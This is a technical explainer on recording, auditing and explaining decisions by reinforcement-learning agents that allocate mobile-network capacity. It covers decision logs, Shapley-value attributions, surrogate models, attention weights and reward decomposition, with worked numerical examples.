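Suppose at 14:05 the policy assigns a probability of 0.62 to keeping the 36/9/5 split, 0.31 to changing it to 30/15/5, and 0.07 to all other actions together. The software lays these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks a random point on it. A number below 0.62 keeps 36/9/5, one between 0.62 and 0.93 selects 30/15/5, and anything higher selects some other action. The software draws 0.71, so the agent changes the split to 30/15/5, which moves six blocks.

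An auditor who reruns the policy on the same readings gets the same probabilities but a new random number. In 69 percent of such reruns the action will differ from the logged one, although nobody has tampered with anything. To reproduce the decision, the auditor needs the number originally drawn, 0.71, or a way to regenerate it. Software usually produces random numbers with a formula that always gives the same sequence from the same starting value, called a seed. The auditor can therefore regenerate the number from the seed and a count of the earlier draws. But the slicing agent draws four times a second, and a single miscount gives the wrong number. Storing the drawn number is safer and takes only a few bytes.

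If the operator kept the probabilities but neither the draw nor the seed, the auditor can't reproduce the decision but can still judge it. A 31 percent chance makes the move unremarkable, while a 2 percent chance would make it worth a closer look. The auditor can also check the probabilities against the log. If an action had a 2 percent chance in each of 1,000 decisions, the agent should have chosen it about 20 times. If the log shows 60, either the probabilities or the log is almost certainly wrong.

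Storing every probability takes a lot of space, however. If each slice must get at least one block, there are 1,176 ways to divide 50 blocks among three slices. With 27 combinations of scheduling rules, that makes 31,752 possible actions, and their probabilities would fill 127 kB per decision. Storing the inputs, the model version and the random draw takes less space, and the probabilities can be recomputed from them when someone asks. Different processors may round slightly differently, so the record should also keep the probability of the chosen action to check against the recomputed value.

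### One complete record

The record below is an example, and all its figures are made up. Each split lists broadband, low-latency and machine-type, in that order. Each step lasts 250 milliseconds.

| Field | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Cell 412, 14:05:00.250, number 202,801 of the day | Fact |
| Model | Policy version 12, autoencoder version 4 | Fact |
| Inputs | 90 readings, none missing. Low-latency buffer up from 1.2 to 3.0 kB, broadband bitrate steady at 8.0 Mbit/s, broadband packet counter changing normally | Fact |
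| Goal and limits | Reward weights 1, 1 and −1 (on rescaled KPIs). Operator's target: low-latency buffer below 2 kB. Limit: at least 5 blocks for low-latency | Fact |
| Probabilities and draw | 36/9/5: 0.62. 30/15/5: 0.31. All others: 0.07. Draw: 0.71 | Fact |
| Action | Chosen 30/15/5, applied 30/15/5, scheduling rules unchanged | Fact |
| Main inputs | Average probability of 30/15/5 is 0.05. The low-latency buffer added 0.22 and all other inputs together 0.04 | Inferred |
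| Expected outcome | Low-latency buffer below 1 kB within 3 steps (2 to 4 steps in nine out of ten simulated runs), broadband at 7.1 Mbit/s | Inferred |
| Main alternative | Keep 36/9/5: low-latency buffer at 4.1 kB after 3 steps, broadband at 8.0 Mbit/s | Inferred |
| Outcome | Low-latency buffer below 1 kB after 5 steps, broadband at 7.0 Mbit/s | Fact |

The broadband packet counter was working, so a dead counter didn't cause this move. The low-latency queue was growing, and if the attribution is right, that raised the probability of choosing 30/15/5 more than anything else did. But the policy was still twice as likely to leave the split alone. The move therefore came at this step rather than a later one by chance, and "the queue was growing" is a true but incomplete reason for it.

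The queue took five steps to drain, which is longer than in nine out of ten simulated runs. One such delay means little, since the queue took at least that long in the other tenth of the runs. If a hundred records showed the same delay, the auditor would suspect that the simulator is inaccurate or that the network has changed since training.

### Cutting the record down

Few readers want the whole record, and how much they need varies from reader to reader. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021) draws on cognitive science for the principle that an acceptable explanation should present the minimum information people need to understand an event.

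| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| Shift engineer | "Cell 412, 14:05: agent moved six blocks from broadband to low-latency. Low-latency queue was growing. It cleared in 1.25 s (forecast 0.75 s). Inputs normal, limits kept." |
| Auditor | The full record, the methods and settings behind each inferred field, the archived model, the neighbouring records, and the reason this decision is in the sample |
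| Customer with the low-latency slice | "At 14:05 a queue built up on your service. We raised its share of the cell's capacity from 18 to 30 percent, and the queue cleared in 1.25 seconds." |

The customer's version leaves out the broadband figures, which may be confidential to someone else. Ericsson's *Explainable AI* uses the term "persona-aware" for explanations tailored to a reader's preferences, intents and access privileges. This tailoring can let the operator make its performance look better than it was. For example, the customer's message could be worded the same even if the agent had let the queue grow for a full minute before acting. Every short version should include the number of the full record so that an auditor can compare the two.

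Research on what people want from explanations supports most of the list and exposes some gaps in it. Miller (2019), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed work from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and they pick one or two causes from a long chain. They generally find causes more satisfying than probabilities.

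Operators can't anticipate every comparison a reader will want. The record compares 30/15/5 with keeping the old split, but a customer might ask why the low-latency slice didn't get 25 blocks. Forecasting the results of all 31,752 actions in advance would be absurd, so the record has to preserve the information needed to make that comparison later. Miller's finding on probabilities is a good reason to leave the 0.31 probability out of the shift engineer's message, but the auditor still needs it because nothing in the network explains the draw.

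In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) argue that an explanation used to hold a decision-maker to account should answer at least one of these questions: which factors mattered most, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. The attribution scores address the main factors, and an auditor can test the effect of changing a factor by altering the stored inputs and rerunning the policy. Explaining why similar cases differed requires comparing two records, so the operator has to store the records in a form that lets an auditor search for similar states. The auditor may find that the readings and the policy were practically identical in both cases and only the random draws differed.

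### Intent reports

Most managers and customers will never open a record from a single base station, but explanations can reach them through the systems that handle intents. Software at the business level turns an intent such as "keep this service's delay below 10 milliseconds" into narrower intents for the service level, which does the same for the radio, transport and core networks. Each level reports back to the one above. In Ericsson's 2026 white paper, these reports can explain why a level rejected an intent, why it can't meet the requirements, or why an action was necessary.

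Much of the format for this information already exists. *TS 128 312* (2026), a 3GPP specification that ETSI republishes, defines an intent report and several states an intent can be in.

- **Rejected.** The receiving system checks whether a new intent is feasible. If it isn't, the feasibility report has to include the reasons, and it may also list the expectations the system can't meet. ETSI's *ZSM PoC 13 Final Report* describes a trial of this check in the radio network, which reserves capacity if the intent is feasible.
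- **Degraded.** The network used to meet the intent and no longer does. The specification recommends extra information about the cause but doesn't require it.
- **Failed.** The system has concluded that it can't meet the intent. Here the specification calls for a reason, such as the events observed during the attempt.

When the network misses a target, the customer is most likely to ask about the degraded state, which has the weaker rule. In the white paper's example, the report gives the status "degraded" with the explanation "Property expectation E2E latency unmet". The customer already knew that something had gone wrong and learns only which target the network missed.

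A fuller answer would combine explanations from several levels. Ericsson describes a hierarchy in which a question about an unmet intent first brings up how the system weighed the narrower intents, then the constraints that ruled out some solutions, and finally the attribution scores that point to a root cause. For the slicing agent, the business report would show that the service missed its delay target, the service report that the delay arose in the radio network, and the radio report that a queue in cell 412 took 1.25 seconds to clear. The radio report could also include the record number. The natural place for it seems to be the specification's optional field for extra information, such as the cells and settings that changed while the system worked on the intent.

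To follow an intent down through the levels, an auditor has to know which intent produced which. In 2025 Ericsson proposed to 3GPP that each intent should identify the chain of earlier intents that led to it. A reviewer raised privacy and security concerns about systems from several vendors. The reply was that the chain contains only identifiers for the intents and their handlers, which a vendor with permission to send an intent could safely share.

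Intent reports have two weaknesses as audit evidence. First, the system derives the figures at the end of an observation period. A 15-minute period covers 3,600 decisions by the slicing agent, so averaging could hide a queue that lasted 1.25 seconds. Second, the system automatically deletes the reports when it deletes the intent. A customer who cancels a service after a dispute could therefore remove evidence about the dispute, unless the operator has copied the reports elsewhere.

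Some reports deliberately leave out actions. In TM Forum's *TR291G Preference of Intent Handling Outcomes*, the system predicts how each possible solution would affect the requirements and reports these outcomes without the technical details. A manager could then choose between a delay of 8 milliseconds with broadband at 7 Mbit/s and a delay of 12 milliseconds with broadband at 8 Mbit/s. This is a sensible choice to offer a manager and presents the alternatives in terms the business side understands, but an auditor who wants to know which blocks moved still has to check the record.

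### Storage, sampling and triggers

At one decision a second, each cell produces 86,400 records a day. With 10,000 cells and 1 kB per record, the operator collects 864 GB a day, or about 158 TB in six months. The slicing agent decides four times as often, so it produces about 3.5 TB a day, or 632 TB in six months.

One kilobyte is tight but feasible. The 90 readings take 360 bytes at four bytes each, and the 90 attribution scores take another 360. That leaves 280 bytes for the identifiers, action, draw and forecasts. The outcome takes no extra space because the readings that follow one action are the inputs to the next decision. A text format like the table above would take several times as much space.

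A large operator can afford to store the 158 TB, which would fit on eight 20 TB disks before backups. Computing the inferred reasons is harder. If the attributions and forecasts for one decision took half a second of processor time, explaining all 864 million daily decisions would occupy 5,000 processors full time, and hardly anyone would read the results.

It makes more sense to store the facts for every decision and compute reasons for only a small share of them. Triggers can select decisions to explain, such as those where the agent runs into a hard limit, chooses an action with a probability below 5 percent, misses a KPI target or acts on unusual readings. But triggers, like hard limits, miss problems nobody foresaw, so the operator also needs a random sample. The rarer the fault the auditor wants to find, the larger the sample must be. If a fault affects one decision in 10,000, a random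 sample of 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one case. A sample of 30,000 has about a 95 percent chance and would take one processor a little over four hours to explain. Software would have to screen most of that sample before a person reviewed the rest.

The remaining explanations can wait until someone asks for them. A second 3GPP proposal titled *Rel 19 pCR TR 28.858 ML explainability* lets an authorised user request local explanations, which the system collects over a period and then reports, possibly for an audit. The proposal assumes a model that learned to produce explanations along with its outputs. The slicing agent produces none, so an investigator would have to compute them from stored inputs and an archived policy. Computing them afterwards suits complaints well, because people who complain usually give a place and a time. However, the operator has to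 store the inputs before anyone knows which period will be investigated.

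## Which inputs drove the action?

An investigator who has the stored readings and the archived policy can start on the inferred reasons, usually with the list of main inputs. In the 14:05 record, the low-latency buffer has an attribution score of 0.22, meaning that it added 0.22 to the probability of choosing 30/15/5. Many attribution methods in network research use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide the result of a joint effort among its participants.

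### Sharing credit between two inputs

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament with 100 seats. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each, party C holds 2, and a vote needs a majority. No party can win alone and any two can win together, so each has a Shapley value of one third. Party C gets as much credit as the others because its support changes the result just as often.

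To explain an agent, an investigator treats the inputs as the parties and the probability of an action as the result. Suppose a simplified slicing agent receives only two inputs and gives the action 30/15/5 a probability of 0.80. The investigator calculates what that probability would be if the agent had less information.

| Inputs the agent knows | Probability of 30/15/5 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
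| Broadband bitrate only | 0.30 |
| Low-latency buffer only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.80 |

If the agent learns the buffer first, the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.60, a gain of 0.40. If it learns the buffer second, the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.80, a gain of 0.50. The buffer's score is the average, 0.45. The bitrate adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.20 when it comes second, so its average is 0.15. The two scores add up to 0.60, the total rise from 0.20 to 0.80.

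With more inputs, the calculation averages over every order in which the agent could learn them:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $C$ is a group of inputs without $i$, $|C|$ is its size, and $v(C)$ is the probability of the action when the agent receives only the inputs in $C$. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $C$ come before $i$. With two inputs, this share is always one half.

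Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies all four of these conditions: the scores add up to the whole change; two inputs that always make the same difference get the same score; an input that never makes a difference gets zero; and an input's score for the sum of two results is the sum of its scores for each. The last condition is useful for the slicing agent, which has 31,752 possible actions. An investigator who wants to know why the agent favoured splits with more low-latency blocks can add up the scores for all of those splits.

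The scores account only for the difference between the starting value and the action's probability, so a reader needs to see the starting value too. If the agent gave 30/15/5 a probability of about 0.80 in nearly every state, the starting value would also be about 0.80 and the scores would add up to almost zero. The action would be the same, but the accurate explanation would be that the agent nearly always chooses it.

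### What does it mean for an input to be unknown?

A trained policy can't run with an input missing. To find the probability "with only the bitrate known", the investigator has to substitute something for the buffer reading, and the scores depend on the substitute.

The simplest method fills in the missing values from other recorded moments, ignoring the known inputs. This can produce network states that never occur. Suppose the broadband bitrate is known to be 8.0 Mbit/s, and the method takes the broadband packet count from a quiet moment when no packets were sent. A working base station can't deliver 8.0 Mbit/s without sending packets. The policy never learned what to do in this state, but it still outputs a probability, which is included in the average.

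Ericsson's engineers used SHAP on the energy-saving agent, and Fiandrino and colleagues tried it on the slicing agent. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that all the approximations in the SHAP software share the weakness of treating inputs as independent. Several earlier studies had applied the software directly to an agent's policy or value estimates without working out what the resulting scores would mean.

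Their alternative averages only over states that the agent visits and that agree with the known inputs:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr]$$

In this formula, $\pi(S,a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $S$, and the condition keeps only the states whose readings in group $C$ match those of the state under investigation. If the bitrate is 8.0 Mbit/s, the packet count now comes from moments when broadband was busy. On a live network, two moments rarely match exactly, so engineers have to train a model to estimate the average.

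This alternative can wrongly credit an input that the policy ignores. Beechey and colleagues describe a self-driving car that reads a road sign at each of two junctions. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car follows the arrows and ignores the distances. But because the distance reveals which junction the car is at, and therefore which way it will turn, the method gives the arrow and the distance 0.25 each. Filling in values independently would give the arrow 0.50 and the distance nothing, but only by inventing signs that point right and show 2 miles.

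Beechey and colleagues prefer to use only real states, but they cite other researchers who prefer the independent method because it always gives an unused input a score of zero. The independent method suits an auditor who wants to know whether the agent reads the broadband packet counter at all, while real states suit one who wants to know which information in the network is associated with the action. If the auditor suspects that a counter is dead, rerunning the policy with that counter frozen is a more direct test than either average.

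### The action, the outcome and the estimate

A score for an action shows what led the agent to choose it, but not whether the choice affected the reward. Beechey and colleagues' framework, Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), therefore calculates separate scores for the action, the outcome and the estimate of the outcome.

- For the **action**, $v(C)$ is the probability of choosing it, as above.
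- For the **outcome**, $v(C)$ is the total reward the agent would actually collect if it knew only the inputs in $C$ whenever it was in this state, and all its inputs everywhere else.
- For the **estimate**, $v(C)$ is the total reward that the agent, or someone watching it, would predict from those inputs. What the agent does stays the same.

The road sign example shows how much these can differ. The car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 on arrival. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map.

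| Score for the arrow on the sign | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome | 0 | 2.5 |
| Estimate of the outcome | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the arrow affects the turn but not the total reward, which is 8 either way. At the second, a car that ignored the sign would turn at random and collect 4 points on average instead of 9. The arrow and the distance share the credit for the 5-point difference. The estimate has a negative score at the first junction because the sign shows that the car is still far from its destination.

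Confusing estimate scores with outcome scores can hide which inputs matter. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its estimate is zero in every position and every square gets an estimate score of zero, even when the agent must block a winning line or lose. In that position, the outcome scores identify the opponent's two marks.

The slicing agent has a critic network that estimates future reward, and an engineer could easily run SHAP on it. The SHAP scores would show how much each input raised or lowered the estimate for the cell's current state. Low broadband traffic might lower that estimate a lot without affecting how the agent splits the blocks, so an auditor shouldn't accept these scores as reasons for the split.

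*BXRL* (2026) notes that outcome scores can be zero for an input that strongly affects the environment, if knowing it doesn't help the agent choose. For example, heavy machine-type traffic might limit what any split can achieve. If the best split is the same with or without that traffic, its outcome score is zero, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it has no effect on the cell.

### Ninety readings and nine compressed values

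Each added input doubles the number of groups in the formula. Two inputs give four groups, but the slicing agent's 90 readings give $2^{90}$, or about $10^{27}$. That is too many to calculate, so the scores for a real agent are approximations.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to predict the scores. They tested the method on versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind. In a version with 8 inputs and 53 states, they could calculate the exact scores, and the predictions had a mean squared error below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, so on a probability scale an explainer that only just met this threshold could easily misjudge the bitrate's 0.15. In a version with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, training still settled after roughly the same number of updates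 as in their other large games, but nobody could check the scores against exact values.

Beechey and Şimşek also tested the explainer while the agent kept learning. Its error jumped whenever the policy changed sharply if it received only one or two updates per policy update, but stayed fairly low with ten or fifty. An operator whose vendor retrains the slicing agent should therefore expect the old explainer to be wrong until the vendor retrains that too. Beechey and Şimşek leave user studies and deployment in real systems to future work, and describe continuous readings such as bitrates as a challenge for the method.

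A simpler way to reduce the computation for the slicing agent is to treat each measurement as a single input. The agent's 90 readings are ten successive values of nine measurements, and few people want separate scores for the buffer at ten moments within a quarter of a second. With nine inputs, there are $2^9 = 512$ groups. Averaging each group over 1,000 recorded states takes about half a million runs of a very small network, which is practical for a sample of decisions. This version fills in values from unrelated moments, so it can still combine measurements that never occur together.

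Scoring the nine compressed values that the autoencoder passes to the actor would be even easier, but these mix several measurements and have no names. Their scores also couldn't identify a faulty counter, because one counter may affect all three compressed values for its slice.

The remedy is to treat the autoencoder and the actor as one policy and score the readings that go into it, which engineers recognise by name. Operators should ask explicitly for scores on these readings, because a vendor could score the compressed values instead and truthfully call the results attributions.

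### Slice requests refused despite free capacity

The most complete network study of SVERL is *Verifying Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Network Slice Admission Control*, by Asdikian, Amro and colleagues (2025). They studied why an agent that accepts or refuses requests for new slices refuses some that the network could carry, and whether explanations could help an operator decide whether to approve the agent.

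The simulated network had 15 nodes, each with 50 to 80 units of processing capacity, joined by links with 30 to 50 units of bandwidth. In each training episode, 50 slice requests arrived one after another, and every accepted slice stayed until the episode ended. Each slice needed three nodes, with 5 to 20 units of processing on each, and 5 to 10 units of bandwidth on each link. The agent was an actor-critic network with a memory layer, so that it could distinguish a brief shortage from lasting congestion. It received 14 inputs describing the request and the network.

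For comparison, the researchers used an optimiser based on integer linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best solution when the choices are whole numbers. For each request, it searched for the way to fit the slice into the network with the fewest links. If it found none, the slice could not fit. The agent's reward depended on whether it agreed with the optimiser.

| Agent's decision | Slice fits | Slice doesn't fit |
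|---|---|---|
| Accept | Revenue divided by cost, between 0 and 1 | −0.4 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0.4 |

After 300 episodes of training, the agent accepted 42 percent of the slices, all of which fit. It refused the other 58 percent. Half of those, or 29 percent of all slices, would also have fit, so refusing them was unnecessary by the optimiser's standard.

Asdikian and colleagues then calculated SVERL scores for the unnecessary refusals. The most influential inputs described the network: how well connected its nodes were, how many links were already carrying slices, and how much bandwidth and processing capacity was free or in use. Low free capacity, poorly connected nodes and long paths usually pushed the agent towards refusing. The slice's own processing and bandwidth needs were among the least important inputs. In a few cases scarce capacity pushed the agent towards accepting, which the researchers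 suggest may reflect other features of the situation.

They think the agent learned to treat a congested network as a risk, even when a particular slice would fit. They suggest that the requests had little influence on its decisions because they were so similar. This is plausible, although a request for 20 units per node is four times as large as one for 5.

The reward table gives a more specific explanation. Suppose a slice has a revenue-to-cost ratio of 0.5 and the agent's 14 summary inputs don't show whether it will fit. If the chance that it fits is $p$, accepting earns $0.5p - 0.4(1-p)$ on average and refusing earns $0.4(1-p)$. Accepting is better only when $p$ is above about 62 percent. An agent that maximizes only the next reward would therefore refuse a slice with a 60 percent chance of fitting, even though most such slices would fit.

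The penalty probably caused the unnecessary refusals, though the agent may have been saving capacity for better requests later, as a good admission policy sometimes should. If it had been, its decisions should have depended on how much capacity each request would use, and according to the scores they hardly did. Retraining the agent with a smaller penalty and counting the unnecessary refusals again would be a good test.

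Asdikian and colleagues say that these explanations can support approval for deployment, because operators can see where the agent's reasons match normal practice and where they don't. They report no trial in which operators used the scores to approve or reject an agent. The optimiser revealed the unnecessary refusals, so an operator could learn without any Shapley values that the agent turns away 29 percent of requests for no good reason. From the scores, the operator also learns that the agent largely disregards the size of a request, which an engineer can follow up by changing the size in a recorded state and running the policy again. The scores would be more informative if the study had also scored the refusals that the optimiser agreed with. If the same inputs mattered equally in both groups, the agent probably couldn't tell necessary refusals from unnecessary ones.

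### Explaining an imitation of the agent

Some researchers avoid the work of explaining the agent directly by explaining a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate it. *Towards Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Optical Networks* (Ayoub, Natalino and Monti, 2024) uses this approach for agents that handle connection requests in a simulated fibre network. For each request, the agent chose one of the five shortest routes or refused the request. Its 28 inputs were the bit rate, the two endpoints, and five measures of the free spectrum on each route.

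The researchers trained three agents under different rules. The first earned 1 point for each connection and 0 for each failure. It could choose a route that had no room, in which case the request failed. The second had the same choices but lost 1 point for each failure. The third had the same penalty but could not choose a route without room. The researchers recorded what each agent did and trained several types of model to predict its choices. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and they then applied SHAP to it.

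The inputs that mattered differed considerably among the agents. The total free spectrum on the shortest route mattered most for the agent without a penalty but fairly little for the agent with blocked routes. Some of the inputs' effects looked odd. For the agent without a penalty, plenty of free spectrum on the third or fourth route pushed the model towards refusing. With the penalty, the model might refuse even when the shortest route had a lot of free spectrum, which the researchers took as a sign of a more conservative policy.

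An auditor should check how well the forest imitated the agents before relying on these explanations. Its accuracy across repeated tests ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 for two of the agents and from 0.77 to 0.91 for the agent with the penalty and no blocked routes. For that agent, the forest's lowest precision on refusals, the decisions the study set out to explain, was 0.67, so one in three of the refusals it predicted in that test was actually a different decision. SHAP explains the forest's predictions whether or not they match the agent's decisions, so an odd reason for refusing may come from the forest and not the agent.

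When no route had room, the agent without a penalty earned 0 whether it refused the request or chose a full route, so it had no incentive to prefer either. An operator would see a failed request in both cases, but the study's scores for "refuse" cover only requests the agent refused outright.

Murcia, Caicedo and colleagues (2025), in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence for RL-based Networking Solutions*, went further and used the explanation to change the agent. Their method, eXplaNet, collects data from an agent, trains a surrogate, explains the surrogate and then adjusts the agent. They applied it to an agent that chooses routes through an emulated copy of GÉANT, the European research network, with 23 nodes and 37 links. The agent learned a table of Q-values by minimising a cost:

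$$R = \beta_1 B + \beta_2 D + \beta_3 L$$

$D$ is delay, $L$ is packet loss, and $B$ is a term that gets smaller as available bandwidth increases. In the original agent, the three weights were equal.

The team collected Q-values under 16 real traffic patterns and trained four models to predict them from the link measurements. The best model, a set of decision trees built with XGBoost, accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the Q-values, compared with 80 percent for linear regression. Bandwidth was the most influential measurement, followed by delay and then loss, according to SHAP and two kinds of plot that show how the prediction changes with each input. The researchers tried new weights that followed this order and kept two versions of the agent. One weighted bandwidth, delay and loss at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other at 0.65, 0.35 and 0.

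In heavy traffic, the average link delay was up to 19 percent lower with the first version than with the original agent, and up to 13 percent lower with the second. Packet loss was up to 64 percent lower with the first version and up to 69 percent lower with the second. In light traffic, the original agent's delay was up to about 19 percent lower than that of the new versions. The new agents preferred high-capacity routes even when these had an extra hop, which helps when the network is congested but adds unnecessary delay when traffic is light.

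The results show that the new weights suit busy hours. They provide less evidence about the value of the explanation, because SHAP can show which inputs influence an agent but not which ones should. Finding that bandwidth already had the most influence isn't in itself a reason to increase its weight, and the study doesn't compare its search with one that tried different weights without any explanation. An agent adjusted in this way has a new policy, so an auditor's approval of the old policy doesn't cover it.

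### Networks that produce their own scores

The methods so far calculate scores after the decision. A self-explaining neural network calculates them on the way to it. In the version that Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025), in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, tested at Ericsson, the policy works out its preference for each action as a weighted sum of the inputs:

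$$f(x) = \theta(x)^{T} x + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, $\theta(x)$ is a list of weights, and $b$ is an optional constant for each action. Unlike an ordinary linear formula, which has fixed weights, this one uses a neural network to compute new weights for each state. Suppose the buffer reads 3.0 and has a weight of 0.5 for the action 30/15/5, and the bitrate reads 8.0 and has a weight of −0.1. The buffer contributes 1.5 and the bitrate contributes −0.8, so the preference for that action is 0.7 before any constant. The software then converts the preferences for all actions into probabilities. The agent adds up these same contributions to make its choice, so no separate program has to estimate them.

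The weights would mean little if they changed wildly between similar states. Training therefore includes a penalty that keeps them steady when the inputs change only slightly, and the engineer sets its strength.

Nowosadko and colleagues tested the idea in a simulator with three users and three base stations. At each step, every user's agent received 13 inputs, such as signal quality and the load on each station, and could connect to a station or disconnect from it. The reward measured the quality of the user's experience. The researchers ran each trained agent for 15 episodes of 1,200 steps and compared it with Dynamic Selection, which they call the best heuristic (a fixed rule of thumb) in current use.

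| Method | Mean return | Median return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep network | 1.803 | 1.890 |
| Self-explaining network | 1.805 | 1.807 |
| Self-explaining network with constants | 1.780 | 1.799 |
| Dynamic Selection | 1.428 | 1.456 |

The paper describes the ordinary deep network as the best performer. Its median is higher than the self-explaining network's, but their means are level. The reported spread around each learned agent's mean is 0.2 or more, so 15 episodes are too few to rank these agents. All three learned agents clearly beat the heuristic. In this small problem, readable scores reduced performance little, if at all, though increasing the steadiness penalty did reduce the return.

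The researchers also compared their scores, averaged over many decisions, with those from three established attribution methods. The scores agreed strongly with DeepLift and InputXGradient, but weakly at best with GradSHAP, which is based on Shapley values. An auditor could therefore get a different list of main inputs by choosing a different method, and the comparison doesn't show which method is right.

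The weights also come from a neural network that is just as opaque as the one it replaces. An investigator can see that the buffer contributed 1.5, but not why the network gave it a weight of 0.5 in this state. The approach needs inputs that people understand, so the slicing agent would have to drop its autoencoder or learn compressed values with a clear meaning. Nowosadko and colleagues add that the scores cover one step at a time and don't capture long-term strategy. An operator can't add this kind of explanation to an existing agent, because the vendor would have to train a new one.

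### Attention weights

Some neural networks contain an attention layer, which gives each input a weight and passes on a weighted mixture. The weights are usually positive and add up to 1, so they look like a list of the main inputs. They also need no extra computation, since the network calculates them anyway. That is an advantage over Shapley values at four decisions a second.

*Interpretable Attention-Based Multi-Agent PPO for Latency Spike Resolution in 6G RAN Slicing* (2026) describes a system with one agent for each slice type and a shared attention layer that coordinates them. The paper argues that the system's explanations are faithful because the operator sees the same weights that guide the allocation.

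Researchers disagree about whether this is enough. The weights are part of the agent's own calculation, which is an advantage over scores from an imitation of the agent. But they show how much of an input the layer passes on, and the rest of the network may discard it or reverse its effect. A weight of 0.7 on the buffer doesn't show whether the long queue made the agent more or less likely to choose 30/15/5.

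Different weights can also produce the same action. Suppose two successive buffer readings are both 3.0 kB. Weights of 0.5 and 0.1 pass on $0.5 \times 3.0 + 0.1 \times 3.0 = 1.8$, and swapping the weights leaves this total unchanged. If the layer treats both readings alike, the agent acts identically after the swap, but the operator sees a different reading at the top of the list.

The same doubt applies to *An Explainable AI Framework for Dynamic Resource Management in Vehicular Network Slicing* (2025), which combines attention with SVERL. The highest weights fall on the vehicles' current and predicted positions, and the paper interprets a high weight on the predicted position as a sign that the agent adjusts in advance to keep the connection good. The agent may do this, but a vehicle's next position is usually close to its current one, so an agent that reacted only to the current position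 could have a high weight on either. A better test of whether the agent acts on the predicted position would be to change that position in a recorded state, leave the current one alone, and check whether the allocation changes.

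## What did the agent expect, and why not another action?

An agent that receives a vehicle's predicted position is using another program's forecast. Scores for the agent's inputs don't reveal what it expects from its own action. In the 14:05 record, the low-latency buffer added 0.22 to the probability of choosing 30/15/5. That score shows which reading mattered, but the agent learned to choose actions for the reward they bring later. A full explanation must also include how quickly the agent expected the queue to drain and how much broadband bitrate it expected to lose in the meantime.

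*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) shows the gap with an agent that sets the quality of streamed video by picking a bitrate for each chunk of a few seconds. The agent chose medium quality at one moment and high quality at another, although the two moments had very similar histories. The paper gives the operator two questions to ask about these moments: why did the agent choose one action over another in the same state, and why did it act differently in two similar states?

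One attempt to explain the agent's choice used LIME, a widely used method that scores inputs by fitting a simple linear formula around a single decision. At both moments examined, LIME listed recent transmission times, chunk sizes and the viewer's buffer as the main inputs for both the chosen video quality and the rejected one. Because the list was the same for both, it couldn't explain the choice. The operator needs a contrastive explanation, which compares the action the agent took with a named alternative, and it has to include the expected outcome of each.

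### Simulating the likeliest future

The simplest way to show what an agent expected is to run a simulator forward from the recorded state, follow the most probable event at each step and present the resulting sequence. Van der Waa and colleagues proposed this in 2018. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method also explains why the agent didn't act differently, by simulating both the agent's policy and one that behaves as the person expected. An engineer could compare the slicing agent with a policy that holds broadband at 36 blocks for the next minute.

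Ruggeri and colleagues point out that this requires a complete model of the environment and considers only one future. That future may not be very likely. If the most probable event at each step has a 70 percent chance, the most likely six-step future has a probability of $0.7^6$, or about 12 percent.

Comparing two actions only by their most likely future can even reverse their ranking. Suppose, using made-up values, that moving the six blocks at 14:05 has a Q-value of 5.0 and leaving the split alone has a Q-value of 3.8, and that a burst of low-latency traffic follows such moments 20 percent of the time.

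| Action | Value if no burst follows (80%) | Value if a burst follows (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move six blocks to low-latency | 5.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Leave the split at 36/9/5 | 6.3 | −6.2 | 3.8 |

Changing the split works like insurance, in that it does slightly worse on most occasions and much better on a few. In the most likely future there is no burst, and leaving the split alone is better, by 6.3 to 5.5. An auditor who saw only this simulation would conclude that the agent had made a mistake.

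### Splitting the value by objective

The slicing agent's reward adds up one term per slice, so its Q-values can be divided in the same way. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed giving each part of the reward its own Q-value and comparing actions part by part:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a), \qquad \Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

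Here $c$ indexes the parts of the reward, $a_1$ is the chosen action, $a_2$ is the alternative, and $\Delta_c$ is the advantage of $a_1$ on part $c$.

| Part of the reward | Move six blocks | Leave the split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband bitrate | 5.0 | 5.8 | −0.8 |
| Machine-type packets | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Low-latency buffer | −1.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 3.8 | +1.2 |

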